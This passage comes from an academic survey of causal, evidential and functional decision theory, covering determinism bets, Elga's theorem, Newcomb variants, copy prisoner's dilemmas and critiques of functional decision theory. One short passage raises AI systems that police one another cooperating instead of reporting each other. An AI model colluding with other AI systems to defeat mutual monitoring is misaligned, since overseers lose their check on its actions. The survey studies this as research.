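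Suzie must therefore leave something out of her cells. If they specify only whether P is true, she has no credence in s3 or s4, so two of the values she needs are undefined. Popper functions can supply them, because she wins $10 in every possible world where P is true and she takes Bet 1, and loses $10 in every world where P is false and she takes Bet 2. The formula then recommends Bet 1. If her cells specify only the laws, she has only one cell, because she is certain what the laws are. In that cell, Bet 1 always loses $1 and Bet 2 always wins $1, so the formula recommends Bet 2.

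Her act doesn't influence the past or the laws, so both sets of cells respect Lewis's ban on influence. A follower of Lewis could object that the cell for the laws is too coarse because it leaves out a past state that her act is evidence about, but the same objection applies to the cells for P. They leave out the laws, and given P, taking Bet 1 would be evidence that the laws are false. Lewis has to exclude the cells that include both the past state and the laws.

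### If the laws or the past would have been different

Lewis kept the past fixed and let a small miracle produce the act. On this view, if Suzie had chosen differently, an actual law of nature would have been false, though not as an effect of her choice. *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (Gallow 2021) uses a pair of bets to show why this is a problem. The agent offered the bets is certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens.

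| | No miracle happens | A miracle happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | pays $10 | pays $0 |
| Bet b | pays $1 | pays $11 |

Bet a is obviously better for someone with these beliefs. But if she is going to take it, she will get $10, and on Lewis's view she would have got $11 from bet b, because taking bet b would have required a miracle. If she is going to take bet b, she will get $1, and bet a would have paid nothing, again because of the miracle. On this view, bet b is $1 better whichever one she takes. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) describe the general result as a bias against deterministic theories. They argue that, according to causal decision theory as it stands, people should deny Newtonian physics however confident they are that it is true. They blame the standard way of assessing counterfactuals rather than the decision theory.

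The philosopher Cian Dorr gives up the fixed past instead. On his view, if someone had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past would have been different all the way back to the initial conditions of the universe. According to Gallow, philosophers who take this view typically hold the *macroscopic* past fixed and suppose that the initial conditions would have differed only microscopically, with no noticeable effects until the moment of choice, so the fingerprints, the memories and the contents of the predictor's boxes would have been the same.

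Gallow's bets can be adapted to Dorr's view by replacing "no miracle happens" with "the initial conditions were c" and supposing that the agent is certain of this. If a different choice would have required different initial conditions, bet b again comes out $1 better whichever bet she takes. But few people are ever certain of the exact initial state of the universe, while many are confident of particular laws. Dorr's view therefore leads to strange advice in fewer realistic decisions than Lewis's does.

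In Dorr's own example, Frank has devoted his life to defending a true deterministic theory. He would like to give $1,000 to charity but is fairly sure that he won't. On Lewis's view, if Frank gave the money, his theory would be false and he would have wasted his life, so by the ordinary counterfactual formula he should keep it. Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, uses the example to test a third response, on which the agent keeps Lewis's counterfactuals but counts only the *effects* of its acts. This strictly causal theory avoids the result, because the falsity of Frank's theory would not be an effect of his donation.

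Schwarz shows that this doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose Frank wants Tim to have a true belief about the theory, and Tim will believe whatever Frank says. If Frank denied the theory, then on Lewis's view it would be false, so Tim would acquire a true belief as an effect of what Frank said. According to the strictly causal theory, Frank should therefore deny a theory he knows to be true.

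The restriction can also leave the weights summing to less than 1. Sobel's definition assigns weights to whole worlds, and most of what happens in a world isn't an effect of any one act. If no unchosen world counts as an effect, an option's utility depends only on the worlds where the agent actually takes it. Someone who is 10% likely to take $1 and 90% likely to take 50 cents would then value the dollar at 10 cents and the 50 cents at 45 cents. Schwarz thinks Sobel can't have intended this.

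### Elga's theorem

These examples concern particular ways of supposing an act, but Elga (2021) begins *Confession of a causal decision theorist* with two questions that apply more widely. If you care only about speaking the truth and are confident that a certain deterministic theory is true, must you say "yes" when asked whether it is? And must you take two boxes when doing so causally dominates taking one? Causal theorists are under pressure to answer "yes" to both, but Elga proves that a very wide range of decision theories can't give both answers.

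Fusco sets out the proof using an agent who can raise a hand or keep it down. Let D be the deterministic theory, and let H be the proposition that the initial conditions were among those that, under D, lead to the agent raising its hand. The two acts have different payoffs in two separate problems.

- **Problem 1:** raising the hand pays k if D is true, and keeping it down pays k if D is false.
- **Problem 2:** the agent gets a large prize, m, if H is true, whatever it does. Keeping the hand down also earns a small sure prize, t.

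Problem 1 is a bet on the laws. Problem 2 is a Newcomb problem in which the large prize depends on the distant past, and keeping the hand down corresponds to taking both boxes.

When the agent supposes that it performs an act, it assigns a probability to each combination of H and D. We can label these probabilities with letters.

| Supposed act | H and D | H and not D | not H and D | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
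| Raises its hand | a | b | x | c |
| Keeps it down | y | d | e | f |

The crucial assumption is that x and y are both zero. If H and D are both true, the agent raises its hand, so that combination has probability zero on the supposition that the agent keeps its hand down. If D is true and H is false, the agent keeps its hand down, so that combination has probability zero on the supposition that the agent raises its hand.

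In Problem 1, raising the hand is better only if k × a is greater than k × (d + f), so

a > d + f.

In Problem 2, raising the hand is worth m × (a + b), and keeping it down is worth m × d + t. Keeping it down is better only if a + b − d is less than t/m. A committed two-boxer keeps its hand down however small t is compared with m, which is possible only if a + b − d is zero or negative. So

a ≤ d − b.

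Together, these require d + f < d − b, and therefore b + f < 0, which is impossible because b and f are probabilities.

The proof covers conditional credence, imaged credence and any other method that gives each act a probability function with those two zeros. To see how the methods fail, suppose the agent has a credence of 0.9 in D and considers the two acts equally likely. Suppose also that, given that D is false, its credence in H is 0.5 whichever act it performs.

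| What the agent keeps fixed | Supposed act | H and D | H and not D | not H and D | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The past | Raises its hand | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The past | Keeps it down | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| The laws | Raises its hand | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| The laws | Keeps it down | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

In Problem 2, an agent that keeps the past fixed has a 0.5 probability of winning the large prize whichever act it chooses, so it takes the small prize as well. But it values betting on D at 0.45k and betting against D at 0.55k, so it bets against D even though it is 90% confident in D. An agent that keeps the laws fixed bets on D, which it values at 0.9k, compared with 0.1k for betting against D. In Problem 2, however, its probability of winning the large prize is 0.95 if it raises its hand and 0.05 if it doesn't, so it raises its hand and gives up any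 small prize worth less than 0.9m.

### Two problems, two sets of credences

Elga's proof uses the same letters in both problems, so it assumes that the agent evaluates both with the same credences. Fusco rejects this assumption. The agent may begin both problems with the same credences, but its credences about its own acts can change as it deliberates, and different prizes can shift them in different directions.

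Fusco illustrates this with a choice like the one between the benefactor's gifts in Damascus and Aleppo. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to take the bus. If you start out confident enough that you will stay, deliberation makes you more confident, and you stay. In a separate Newcomb problem, another predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever she expected. You start with the same credences as in the first problem, but leaving is better by $5 whatever they are, so you become confident that you will leave and act on that new credence.

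Fusco treats the laws as a predictor of this kind. In Problem 1, the agent becomes confident that it will raise its hand, and therefore that H is true. In Problem 2, it becomes confident of the opposite. Elga's theorem shows that no single set of credences supports both choices, but it doesn't rule out that an agent could start with one set and make both choices.

Fusco argues that if the agent has to face both problems at once, and so can't have two sets of credences, the payoffs have to be added together, which produces a different problem. If D is true and H is false, for example, raising the hand pays k and keeping it down pays t. Unless t is greater than k, keeping the hand down no longer dominates, so causal theorists have no prior commitment to it.

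But changing the credences isn't enough by itself. Let q be the agent's credence that it will raise its hand, and keep the other figures from the example. If the agent always holds the past fixed, betting on D is worth 0.9q × k and betting against D is worth (0.1 + 0.9q) × k. Betting against D is better by 0.1k whatever q is, so deliberation can't reverse the ranking. If the agent always holds the laws fixed, its probabilities in Problem 2 don't depend on q, and it still gives up the small prize. To reach both answers causal theorists want, the agent seems to need to hold the laws fixed in Problem 1 and the past fixed in Problem 2.

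Fusco doesn't say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, and argues that the deliberative approach doesn't need to. An agent can be certain of determinism and still work out whether to go to Hoboken or Secaucus, because the money depends only on a prediction that the agent can hold fixed. That is right about Hoboken and Secaucus, but in Problem 1 the payoff depends on whether the laws are true.

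James Joyce has a different response to Ahmed's cases, which Fusco finds plausible on a strict understanding of determinism. If D is true, one of the agent's apparent options is impossible, so the agent isn't really facing a decision. It can therefore ignore the possibilities where D is true, however likely they are, and choose on the basis of those where D is false. An agent that reasons this way will keep its hand down when it faces both of Elga's problems at once. But in Problem 1 alone, even an agent that is 99% confident in D would bet against it, since that is the only bet that pays when D is false.

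### Letting the decision settle what stays fixed

If what an agent ought to hold fixed depended on the decision, it could hold the laws fixed in one problem and the past fixed in the other. *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* (McNamara 2024) develops a version of causal decision theory that appeals to context. According to Gallow, McNamara holds that in decisions like Ahmed's, the counterfactuals needn't hold either the initial conditions or the laws fixed. Suzie can then reason that she would lose $1 by taking Bet 1 and win $1 by taking Bet 2.

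This would explain why people's judgements change from case to case. Ordinary counterfactuals also depend on context, as the story of Jim and Jack illustrated. The difficulty is to say what selects the right context without first assuming which choice is correct. If a prize that depends on the past is a reason to let the past vary, then an agent in Newcomb's problem could let the prediction vary for the same reason and would take one box. A contextual theory has to explain why the agent should hold fixed a prediction made yesterday but not a state of the universe from 10 million BC.

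*Decision, causality, and predetermination* proposes a general rule instead. For each option, the agent should assume that the option is compatible with every fact its decision doesn't causally affect, and evaluate the option at possible worlds that match the actual one in all those facts. In Suzie's case, these facts include the past and the laws. If Bet 1 is compatible with them, P is false and she loses $1. If Bet 2 is compatible, P is true and she wins $1. So she should take Bet 2.

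The rule is also meant to agree with causal theorists about Newcomb's problem. It may agree with them when the agent thinks that the facts she can't affect leave both options open. But someone certain of determinism thinks that an option is compatible with the past and the laws only if she will take it. For her, making the assumption is much like conditioning on the act. If the rule's probabilities satisfy Elga's assumptions, the rule can't recommend both betting on D in Problem 1 and taking the small prize in Problem 2.

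### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow wants causal theorists to be able to say that neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different. He presents the obstacle as a conflict between four claims about an agent in a deterministic world who actually chooses a:

1. If the agent hadn't chosen a, there would not have been a miracle.
2. If it hadn't chosen a, the initial conditions would have been the same.
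3. If it hadn't chosen a, something would have been different.
4. If Q would have been true and R would have been true, then anything that Q and R together guarantee would have been true as well.

The initial conditions and the absence of miracles together guarantee every actual truth. So the first two claims and the fourth imply that everything would have been just as it is, which contradicts the third. Lewis rejects the first claim and Dorr the second. Rejecting the third would be worse, because then nothing would depend on what anyone does and every option would have the same utility. Gallow rejects the fourth.

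His reason is that causal counterfactuals presuppose facts about what influences what. Supposing a different act changes only what that act influences. The agent's choice doesn't influence the initial conditions or whether there are miracles, so each of the first two claims is true by itself. The agent in Gallow's examples can then take the sensible bet both on the absence of miracles and on the initial conditions, since each bet concerns only one of them.

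This also removes the zeros from Elga's table. If neither act affects D or H, the agent in the example can keep its original credences of 0.9 in D and 0.5 in H under both suppositions. It then bets on D and also takes the small prize.

These numbers no longer describe possible worlds. If the two propositions keep their credences and stay independent, the agent assigns 0.45 to the contradiction "D is true, H is false, and I raise my hand". An imaging function can't produce this result, because it moves credence only to possible worlds, and any consequence of two propositions is true at every possible world where both are true. A causal theorist who accepts Gallow's counterfactuals must therefore either calculate utilities from individual counterfactuals, as Gibbard and Harper did, or generalise imaging again.

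It is also unclear whether Gallow's view helps Suzie. P concerns only what the past was like, given the actual laws. If the past would have been the same whatever she did, P would presumably have had the same truth value, and Bet 1 would still be $9 better. On Gallow's view, causal decision theory would then no longer recommend betting against the laws, but it would still recommend the bet that Ahmed used against it.

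### Control over two things together

Gallow denies that if the past and the laws are each beyond an agent's control, their combination must be too, although this seems to follow. The counterexample comes from quantum mechanics and assumes an interpretation on which measurements have genuinely chancy outcomes. Two photons are heading for a filter that lets through 90% of horizontally polarised photons and 10% of vertically polarised ones. The agent can prepare the pair to have either the same polarisation or opposite polarisations. Either way, each photon is equally likely to turn out horizontal or vertical.

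Either way, each photon has a 50% chance of getting through, so the agent has no control over whether the first one does or over whether the second one does. But the chance that *both* get through depends on its choice:

same polarisation: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41%

opposite polarisations: 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%.

This example refutes the general principle that an agent who lacks control over each of two things also lacks control over their conjunction. It is less clear that the example covers determinism, because it relies on chances between 0 and 1. If two propositions each had a chance of 1 whatever the agent did, the probability axioms would give their conjunction a chance of 1 too. Someone who thinks the past and the laws each have a chance of 1 whatever the agent does therefore needs a further reason to think that the agent controls their conjunction.

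Gallow uses the example against Brian Hedden, who argues that an agent should rely on counterfactuals instead of causation. Hedden's case has the same payoffs as Suzie's, but replaces P with Q, which says that the initial state of the universe and the laws, *whatever the laws are*, entail that the agent takes Bet 2. Hedden argues that the agent can't influence the initial state or the laws, so causal decision theory must treat Q and its negation as dependency hypotheses. Bet 1 then dominates, whereas Hedden thinks counterfactual decision theory recommends Bet 2.

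The change from P to Q matters, because Suzie could have taken Bet 1 while P was true if the laws had been different, but no possible world combines Bet 1 with Q. By Lewis's own requirement, then, Q isn't a dependency hypothesis. Gallow works out what Lewis's theory implies instead. Suppose Suzie is going to take Bet 2, so that Q is true and she will win $1. If she had taken Bet 1, Q would have been false and she would have lost $1. Now suppose she is going to take Bet 1 and lose $1. If she had taken Bet 2, there would have been a miracle, the laws would not have determined her choice, and she would have lost $10. If p is her credence that she will take Bet 2, then

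U(Bet 1) = −1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

Bet 2 is better only if p is above 9/11, or about 82%. As with the gifts in Hoboken and Secaucus, under the theory she should do whatever she is already confident enough that she will do.

Hedden thinks instead that the laws of the miraculous world would still be deterministic, with an exception for the place where the miracle happens. Q would then be true in that world, and Bet 2 would always win. Gallow replies that Lewis counted only regularities as laws, and a one-off exception isn't a regularity. But both are describing what follows from the same counterfactuals. If Lewis's miracles lead to bad advice here, they will do so in any counterfactual theory that uses them.

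Gallow also urges caution about calling the advice bad. If Suzie is sure that she can't affect the payoffs and is confident that she will take Bet 1, she is confident that she would lose $9 more with Bet 2.

### The evidentialist's conclusion

These bets pose no problem for evidential decision theory. It recommends Bet 2 to Suzie. In the example for Elga's theorem, its conditional credences are the same as the probabilities of the agent who keeps the laws fixed, so it recommends betting on D and giving up the small prize. The theorem doesn't count against evidentialists, because they already reject taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

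*Causal Decision Theory is false* concludes that causal theorists look at the wrong worlds. Suppose an oracle says that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal but that Nadal will win all those on clay. Someone betting on a clay match should ignore the 95%. Likewise, the paper argues, Suzie should ignore how Bet 1 does in worlds where the laws are broken, because she knows she doesn't live in one. A causal theorist would answer that every comparison between acts involves worlds the agent doesn't live in, since the agent takes only one of the options. That answer explains why Suzie has to consider worlds that aren't actual, but not why she has to consider ones that break laws she is certain of.

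The paper notes that causal theorists could recommend Bet 2 if they adopted the agency theory of causation associated with Huw Price. On that theory, a cause is whatever a free agent can use to control something else, so Suzie's choice does affect whether P was true in 10 million BC. The paper objects that every human action would then affect all of its own determining causes, which makes it doubtful that the theory is about causation at all.

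David Albert and Barry Loewer defend a milder view, that people have some influence over the microscopic past but none over the macroscopic past. This would let Suzie take Bet 2 for causal reasons. It would also let the agent in Problem 2 bet on D and give up the small prize, because H describes a microscopic state that the agent's act influences, so keeping its hand down doesn't causally dominate. In Newcomb's original problem, the agent would still take both boxes, because the prediction, which has already determined whether a box contains a million dollars, is part of the macroscopic past. The view leads to a bad choice in Gallow's bet on the initial conditions, which an agent could face only if it were certain of the universe's exact initial microscopic state.

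## Causal models that contain the agent's decision procedure

The initial state of the universe can determine an agent's choice only through what goes on inside the agent. The earlier graph for Newcomb's problem represented this with one variable, the agent's disposition, and allowed the agent to act against that disposition. We can instead include the agent's decision procedure in the graph, which is the physical or computational process that produces its choice. The act is then a fixed function of the procedure and its inputs. An agent that supposes a different act has to decide whether to suppose a different procedure as well.

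### When its causes settle the act

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that it has a one-boxing procedure or a two-boxing procedure, and that it always does what its procedure outputs. The predictor examines the procedure and misreads it 10% of the time. The four worlds then have the same credences as in the original model, but the errors now come from the predictor. The agent has zero credence in taking both boxes with a one-boxing procedure. If it evaluates two-boxing by adjusting for the procedure, it gets

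U(two-box) = 0.5 × V(two-box and one-boxing procedure) + 0.5 × V(two-box and two-boxing procedure),

and the first of these values is undefined. Lewis's formula with one cell for each procedure is the same sum, so it fails too. In general, once the cells specify the procedure and all its inputs, each cell gives positive credence to only one option, and neither formula can evaluate the others.

In this example, the agent can avoid the problem by using coarser cells. Apart from the act, only the prediction affects the payoff, and each prediction sometimes occurs with each act. Adjusting for the prediction alone gives the usual $500,000 and $501,000. But this wouldn't work if the predictor were infallible.

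The do-operator gives an answer either way. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, explains the calculation. The credence of a complete course of events is a product with one factor for each variable, which is the variable's probability given its direct causes. To evaluate an act, the agent drops the factor for the act and keeps the rest:

C(procedure) × C(prediction | procedure) × C(payoff | prediction and act).

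The dropped factor, C(act | procedure), is the one that was zero. The last factor must come from the rules of the game, because the agent may have zero credence in some combinations of prediction and act.

This calculation sets the act directly, overriding the procedure, so it describes an agent who takes both boxes even though its procedure outputs one-boxing. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein grant that a graph with the action as an atomic node may be good enough in practice, but doubt that it lets causal decision theory identify the best action. The alternative is to vary the procedure's output and let the act follow. This makes a difference only if something else the agent cares about also depends on the procedure.

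### A dilemma against an exact copy

The difference is clearest when an agent that cares only about its own payoff plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, which is in another room and has the same information.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

Let q be the agent's credence that the copy will cooperate. If the agent varies only its own act, q stays the same, so

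U(cooperate) = 3q

U(defect) = 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q.

Defecting is better by 1 + q. The advantage is at least 1 whatever the agent believes about the copy.

If the agent varies the output of the procedure that both players run, both acts change together. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting 1, so the agent should cooperate. These are also the news values, since the agent is certain that its copy will do whatever it does.

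Coarser cells don't help Lewis's formula here. The agent still needs to know what the copy does, and it has zero credence in defecting while the copy cooperates or cooperating while the copy defects. Popper functions can supply the missing values for these two cases, 5 and 0 respectively, and the formula then recommends defecting.

Because the two players always match, q is also the agent's credence that it will itself cooperate. An agent that begins with q at 0.9 values defecting at 4.6 and cooperating at 2.7. As it deliberates, it becomes more confident that it will defect, and therefore that the copy will. By the end, it values defecting at 1, the payoff it receives.

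### Spohn's decision nodes

Spohn was a committed two-boxer from 1976 but later argued that causal theorists should take one box. His *reflexive* decision theory distinguishes an act from the decision that causes it. The decision has its own variable, which represents the beliefs and desires that produce an intention. Ordinary decision models omit this variable and treat the act as uncaused. A reflexive model includes it and allows it to have effects besides the act.

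Spohn begins with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scan will reveal whether you intend to, and you get the money whether or not you then drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't honestly intend to. Spohn replies that if you make a real decision tonight, it causes both the result of the scan and your drinking tomorrow. Deciding to drink therefore brings you $10,000 and a few bad hours, which is better than neither. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider at noon.

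Spohn gives Newcomb's problem the same structure, with the decision as the common cause of the act and the prediction. Ellery Eells had proposed a different graph, in which some background factor influences both the prediction and the decision. On Eells's graph, an agent that knows its own decision learns nothing more about the prediction from its act, so it should take both boxes. On Spohn's graph, deciding to take one box makes it likely that the million is there.

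To keep this information in an ordinary model that leaves out the decision, Spohn draws an arrow from the act to the prediction, even though the prediction came earlier. The arrow means only that the two share a cause, not that the act causes the prediction. The do-operator would cut an arrow running the other way, so effects of the decision that came before the act would drop out, while those that came after it would still count. Spohn sees no reason to treat them differently.

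He argues that this is still causal decision theory, because every arrow in the full graph is an ordinary causal one. He still advises the smoker with the cancer gene to smoke. But if the desire to smoke caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person would avoid having the desire and so wouldn't smoke.

Spohn admits that the timing is the weak point. In the toxin puzzle, the agent still has until midnight to decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor has usually finished before the agent hears about the boxes. Spohn suggests that a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this when it deliberates, just as people may discover they have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa. That might explain how the predictor got the prediction right, but it doesn't help an agent that finds it has no such commitment. Its decision now comes too late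 to influence the prediction, so by causal standards it should take both boxes.

Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003) applies the same idea to the prisoner's dilemma, where the two players' decisions may be causally entangled. It proposes a new kind of equilibrium, in which the players' acts may be correlated and every act with positive probability must maximise that player's expected utility conditional on the act. Mutual cooperation can be such an equilibrium. But if both players are certain to cooperate, defecting has probability zero, so its conditional utility is undefined.

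Spohn mentions two ways to fill the gap, infinitesimal probabilities and Popper functions, and prefers the second. His official definition instead uses a sequence of distributions that approaches the equilibrium and gives every combination of actions positive probability. For example, suppose mutual defection has probability 0.01, each outcome where only one player defects has probability 0.0001, and mutual cooperation has the remaining probability. Conditional on one player defecting, the other defects about 99% of the time, so defecting is worth about 1.04 and cooperating almost 3. If the probabilities of the mismatched outcomes keep shrinking faster than that of mutual defection, these values approach 1 and 3.

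We could also approach certain cooperation with the figures reversed, giving each mismatch a probability of 0.01 and mutual defection 0.0001. Defecting would then be worth about 4.96. The definition requires only that *some* suitable series exists, and it also counts mutual defection as an equilibrium. The definition therefore shows that cooperation can be rational if the players' decisions are linked in the right way, but we can't tell from the probabilities whether they are.

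### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which answers the question "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" The same function can operate in several places at once, such as in an agent, in its copy and in a predictor that simulates it. The agent should suppose that all of them give the same output. In the notation of the causal formula,

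U(A) = Σ C(S | do(the procedure outputs A)) × V(A and S), summing over the states S.

Soares and Levinstein present the theory as a revision of Lewis's. They keep dependency hypotheses but build them from conditionals about what would happen if the *procedure* output each act. On one such hypothesis in the copy dilemma, the copy would cooperate if the procedure output cooperation and defect if it output defection. A causal theorist's hypotheses instead hold the copy's act fixed, which is why Soares and Levinstein call them "systematically impoverished".

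They argue for this with Death on Olympus. As in their version of Death in Damascus, Death's predictions are never wrong and surviving is worth $1,000 to you. But you can go to either city for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk to the gods first, which is worth $1,501 to you.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
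| **Go to Damascus** | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Go to Aleppo** | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Climb Olympus** | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than going to either city, so no standard causal theory recommends it. But people who go to a city die there and get nothing, while people who climb get $500. A functional agent reasons that Death would be wherever its decision procedure sent it, so it climbs.

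Soares and Levinstein think this example is stronger than the coin case in *Dicing with Death*, because some unusual version of causal theory might recommend paying for the coin. A causal theorist could answer that a climber meets Death on the summit, and so would have lived and gained another $500 by going to either city. This is the usual argument for two-boxing, and someone who accepts it there has little reason to abandon it here.

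Evidential theorists also climb. To separate their theory from functional theory, Soares and Levinstein use a case called XOR Blackmail. You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest, accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true, and sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of these is the case:

- you have no termites and will pay when you get the letter
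- you have termites and will not pay.

Once you receive the letter, you have no termites and lose $1,000 conditional on paying, and you have termites and lose $1,000,000 conditional on refusing. An evidential theorist therefore pays. But your decision procedure affects only whether the letter arrives, not whether you have termites. If such rumours are true 1% of the time, an agent whose procedure is to refuse loses an average of $10,000 from termites. An agent whose procedure is to pay loses the same $10,000, plus $1,000 in the other 99% of cases, for an average of $10,990. Functional and causal theorists both refuse.

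The procedure's position in the graph determines whether functional theory ignores a correlation, and the theory restricts that position. In another case, Murder Lesion, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Shooting is worth 10 if it hits and −30 if it misses, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of people have a brain lesion that makes them much more likely to shoot and certain to miss if they do. We can't draw an arrow from the lesion to the procedure's output, because a fixed function with fixed inputs has the same output in every brain.

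Soares and Levinstein therefore suppose that the lesion affects whether people shoot or refrain automatically, without consulting the procedure. When the procedure is in control, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so the procedure recommends shooting. People who shoot may still do worse on average than people who refrain, because more of them have the lesion. Soares and Levinstein attribute this to factors the procedure doesn't control. Causal theorists explain two-boxers' empty boxes in much the same way, but they count the contents of the box among the factors the agent doesn't control.

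### Rules as nodes in the graph

These theories differ in more than one way, which makes it hard to tell which difference leads to each recommendation. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate the differences by giving each ordinary variable a second variable, its *mechanism*, which sets the variable's probabilities given its other causes. The mechanism for an act is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what to do for each possible observation.

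In a causal model of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to its act, and another runs from the decision rule to the rule that governs the prediction. If the agent sets its act, it cuts the first arrow, and the prediction doesn't change. If it sets the decision rule, both the act and the prediction change.

The agent also has to decide whether to take its observations into account. In one version of the problem, the predictor puts $1 million in one of two transparent boxes only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing the money there. An agent that sees the million and conditions on it can gain an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that would do this average $11,000, while agents that would take one box on seeing the million and both on seeing an empty box average $990,010. An *updateless* agent chooses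 the rule with the best expected result without conditioning on what it has seen, so it takes one box when it sees the million.

If the predictor forecast how many boxes the agent would take, an agent could make every forecast wrong by taking one box if and only if the million was missing. MacDermott and colleagues avoid such loops by making accurate predictions depend on the agent's rule instead of its act.

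Finally, the agent must decide what changing its rule would involve. In the copy dilemma, both players' rules come from the same source code. The agent could suppose that the physical result of compiling the code changes only in its own case, which leaves the copy's rule the same. Or it could suppose that the code compiles differently everywhere, which changes the copy's rule too. MacDermott and colleagues call the second a *logical* intervention. They obtain six theories by combining these choices.

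| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Functional, but conditioning on observations | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

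The updateless causal agent takes one box but defects against its copy. Its rule influences a predictor that inspects that rule, but has no physical influence on the copy's rule, because each rule comes separately from the source code. If the predictor instead compiled its own copy of the code, the agent would presumably treat the predictor like the copy and take both boxes. So an agent with its procedure in the graph will cooperate with its copy only if it also treats the procedure as shared by both players.

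MacDermott and colleagues point out that this creates a problem for functional theory, because nobody has described an experiment that would show what follows from a logical intervention. An agent can learn the probabilities for evidential theory by watching similar agents, those for causal theory by randomly assigning acts to them, and those for updateless causal theory by randomly assigning rules. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional theory, since it needs only observed correlations and the two seem to disagree only in cases that may not be well defined.

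They also think the choice matters for AI systems, whose code other agents can copy or inspect. Some safety proposals rely on several systems policing one another, and these proposals might fail if the systems reason as functional theory recommends and cooperate.

### Which processes run the same procedure?

The copy dilemma stipulates that both players run the same procedure. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about whether two systems do. He imagines a foreign calculator that is exactly like ours except that it shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means what it means to us, and the same function if it means the opposite in that country, but nothing in the machines settles which reading is right. A simulation of an agent raises the same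 question, so functional decision theory may recommend one box or two depending on how we read the simulation's output.

Soares and Levinstein admit that their theory needs an account of when two algorithms are similar and that they don't have one. They think it is clear enough what to say about their own examples. This reply is fair for an exact physical copy, since any reasonable way of reading one player's output applies equally to the other, but it is less convincing for a predictor that uses a rough model of the agent. MacAskill adds that on most accounts of computation, a single process runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy had the same structure as the agent's procedure, supposing that the procedure gave a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too.

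Predictors also don't have to simulate anyone. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and English people two, and the predictor goes by nationality. Functional theory would then seem to recommend taking two boxes, although its supporters hoped to justify taking one. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that they could simply accept this. MacAskill thinks that would remove much of the theory's appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. But functional theorists have to disregard some reliable correlations if they are to ignore the gene that causes both smoking and cancer. An evidential theorist can treat every reliable predictor alike only by giving up the distinction between correlations that depend on the agent's decision procedure and those that don't.

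MacAskill also objects that the distinction has no natural boundary. We could start with a brain lesion that directly determines both the choice and the contents of the box, then add a simple device that reads the lesion and fills the box, and gradually make the device more sophisticated. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch the theory's advice from two boxes to one. A functional theorist could let dependence come in degrees, but with the usual prizes even a slight dependence would favour one box, so the advice would still change near the start of the series.

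### Knowingly taking the worse option

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that the theory recommends options that are plainly worse in the agent's actual situation. Suppose you can pay a blackmailer $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin you, and you will never face blackmail again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who would refuse. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it "isn't on the table".

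MacAskill's example is more extreme. You must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see that it contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor that is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it expected you to choose the right-hand box. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory implies that you should take the left-hand box. He thinks any plausible theory should respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent with no uncertainty about its situation or its payoffs should choose the option with the highest payoff.

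People who argue for taking the bomb evaluate your decision procedure from before you look in the boxes. If your procedure is to take the left-hand box even when you see a bomb in it, the box will almost certainly be empty and you will save $100. Unless you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion, this procedure has the better expected result. But you have already looked, and you know you are in the one case where it kills you. It is hard to see why the other cases should still count.

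The classification by MacDermott and colleagues helps show that the advice to take the bomb comes from refusing to condition on what you see. A functional agent that conditions on its observations takes both transparent boxes when it sees the million, and by the same reasoning should avoid the bomb. It still cooperates with its copy, because it has observed nothing about the copy's choice. Someone can therefore reject the advice to take the bomb and still accept the argument for varying the shared procedure, although Schwarz rejects both.

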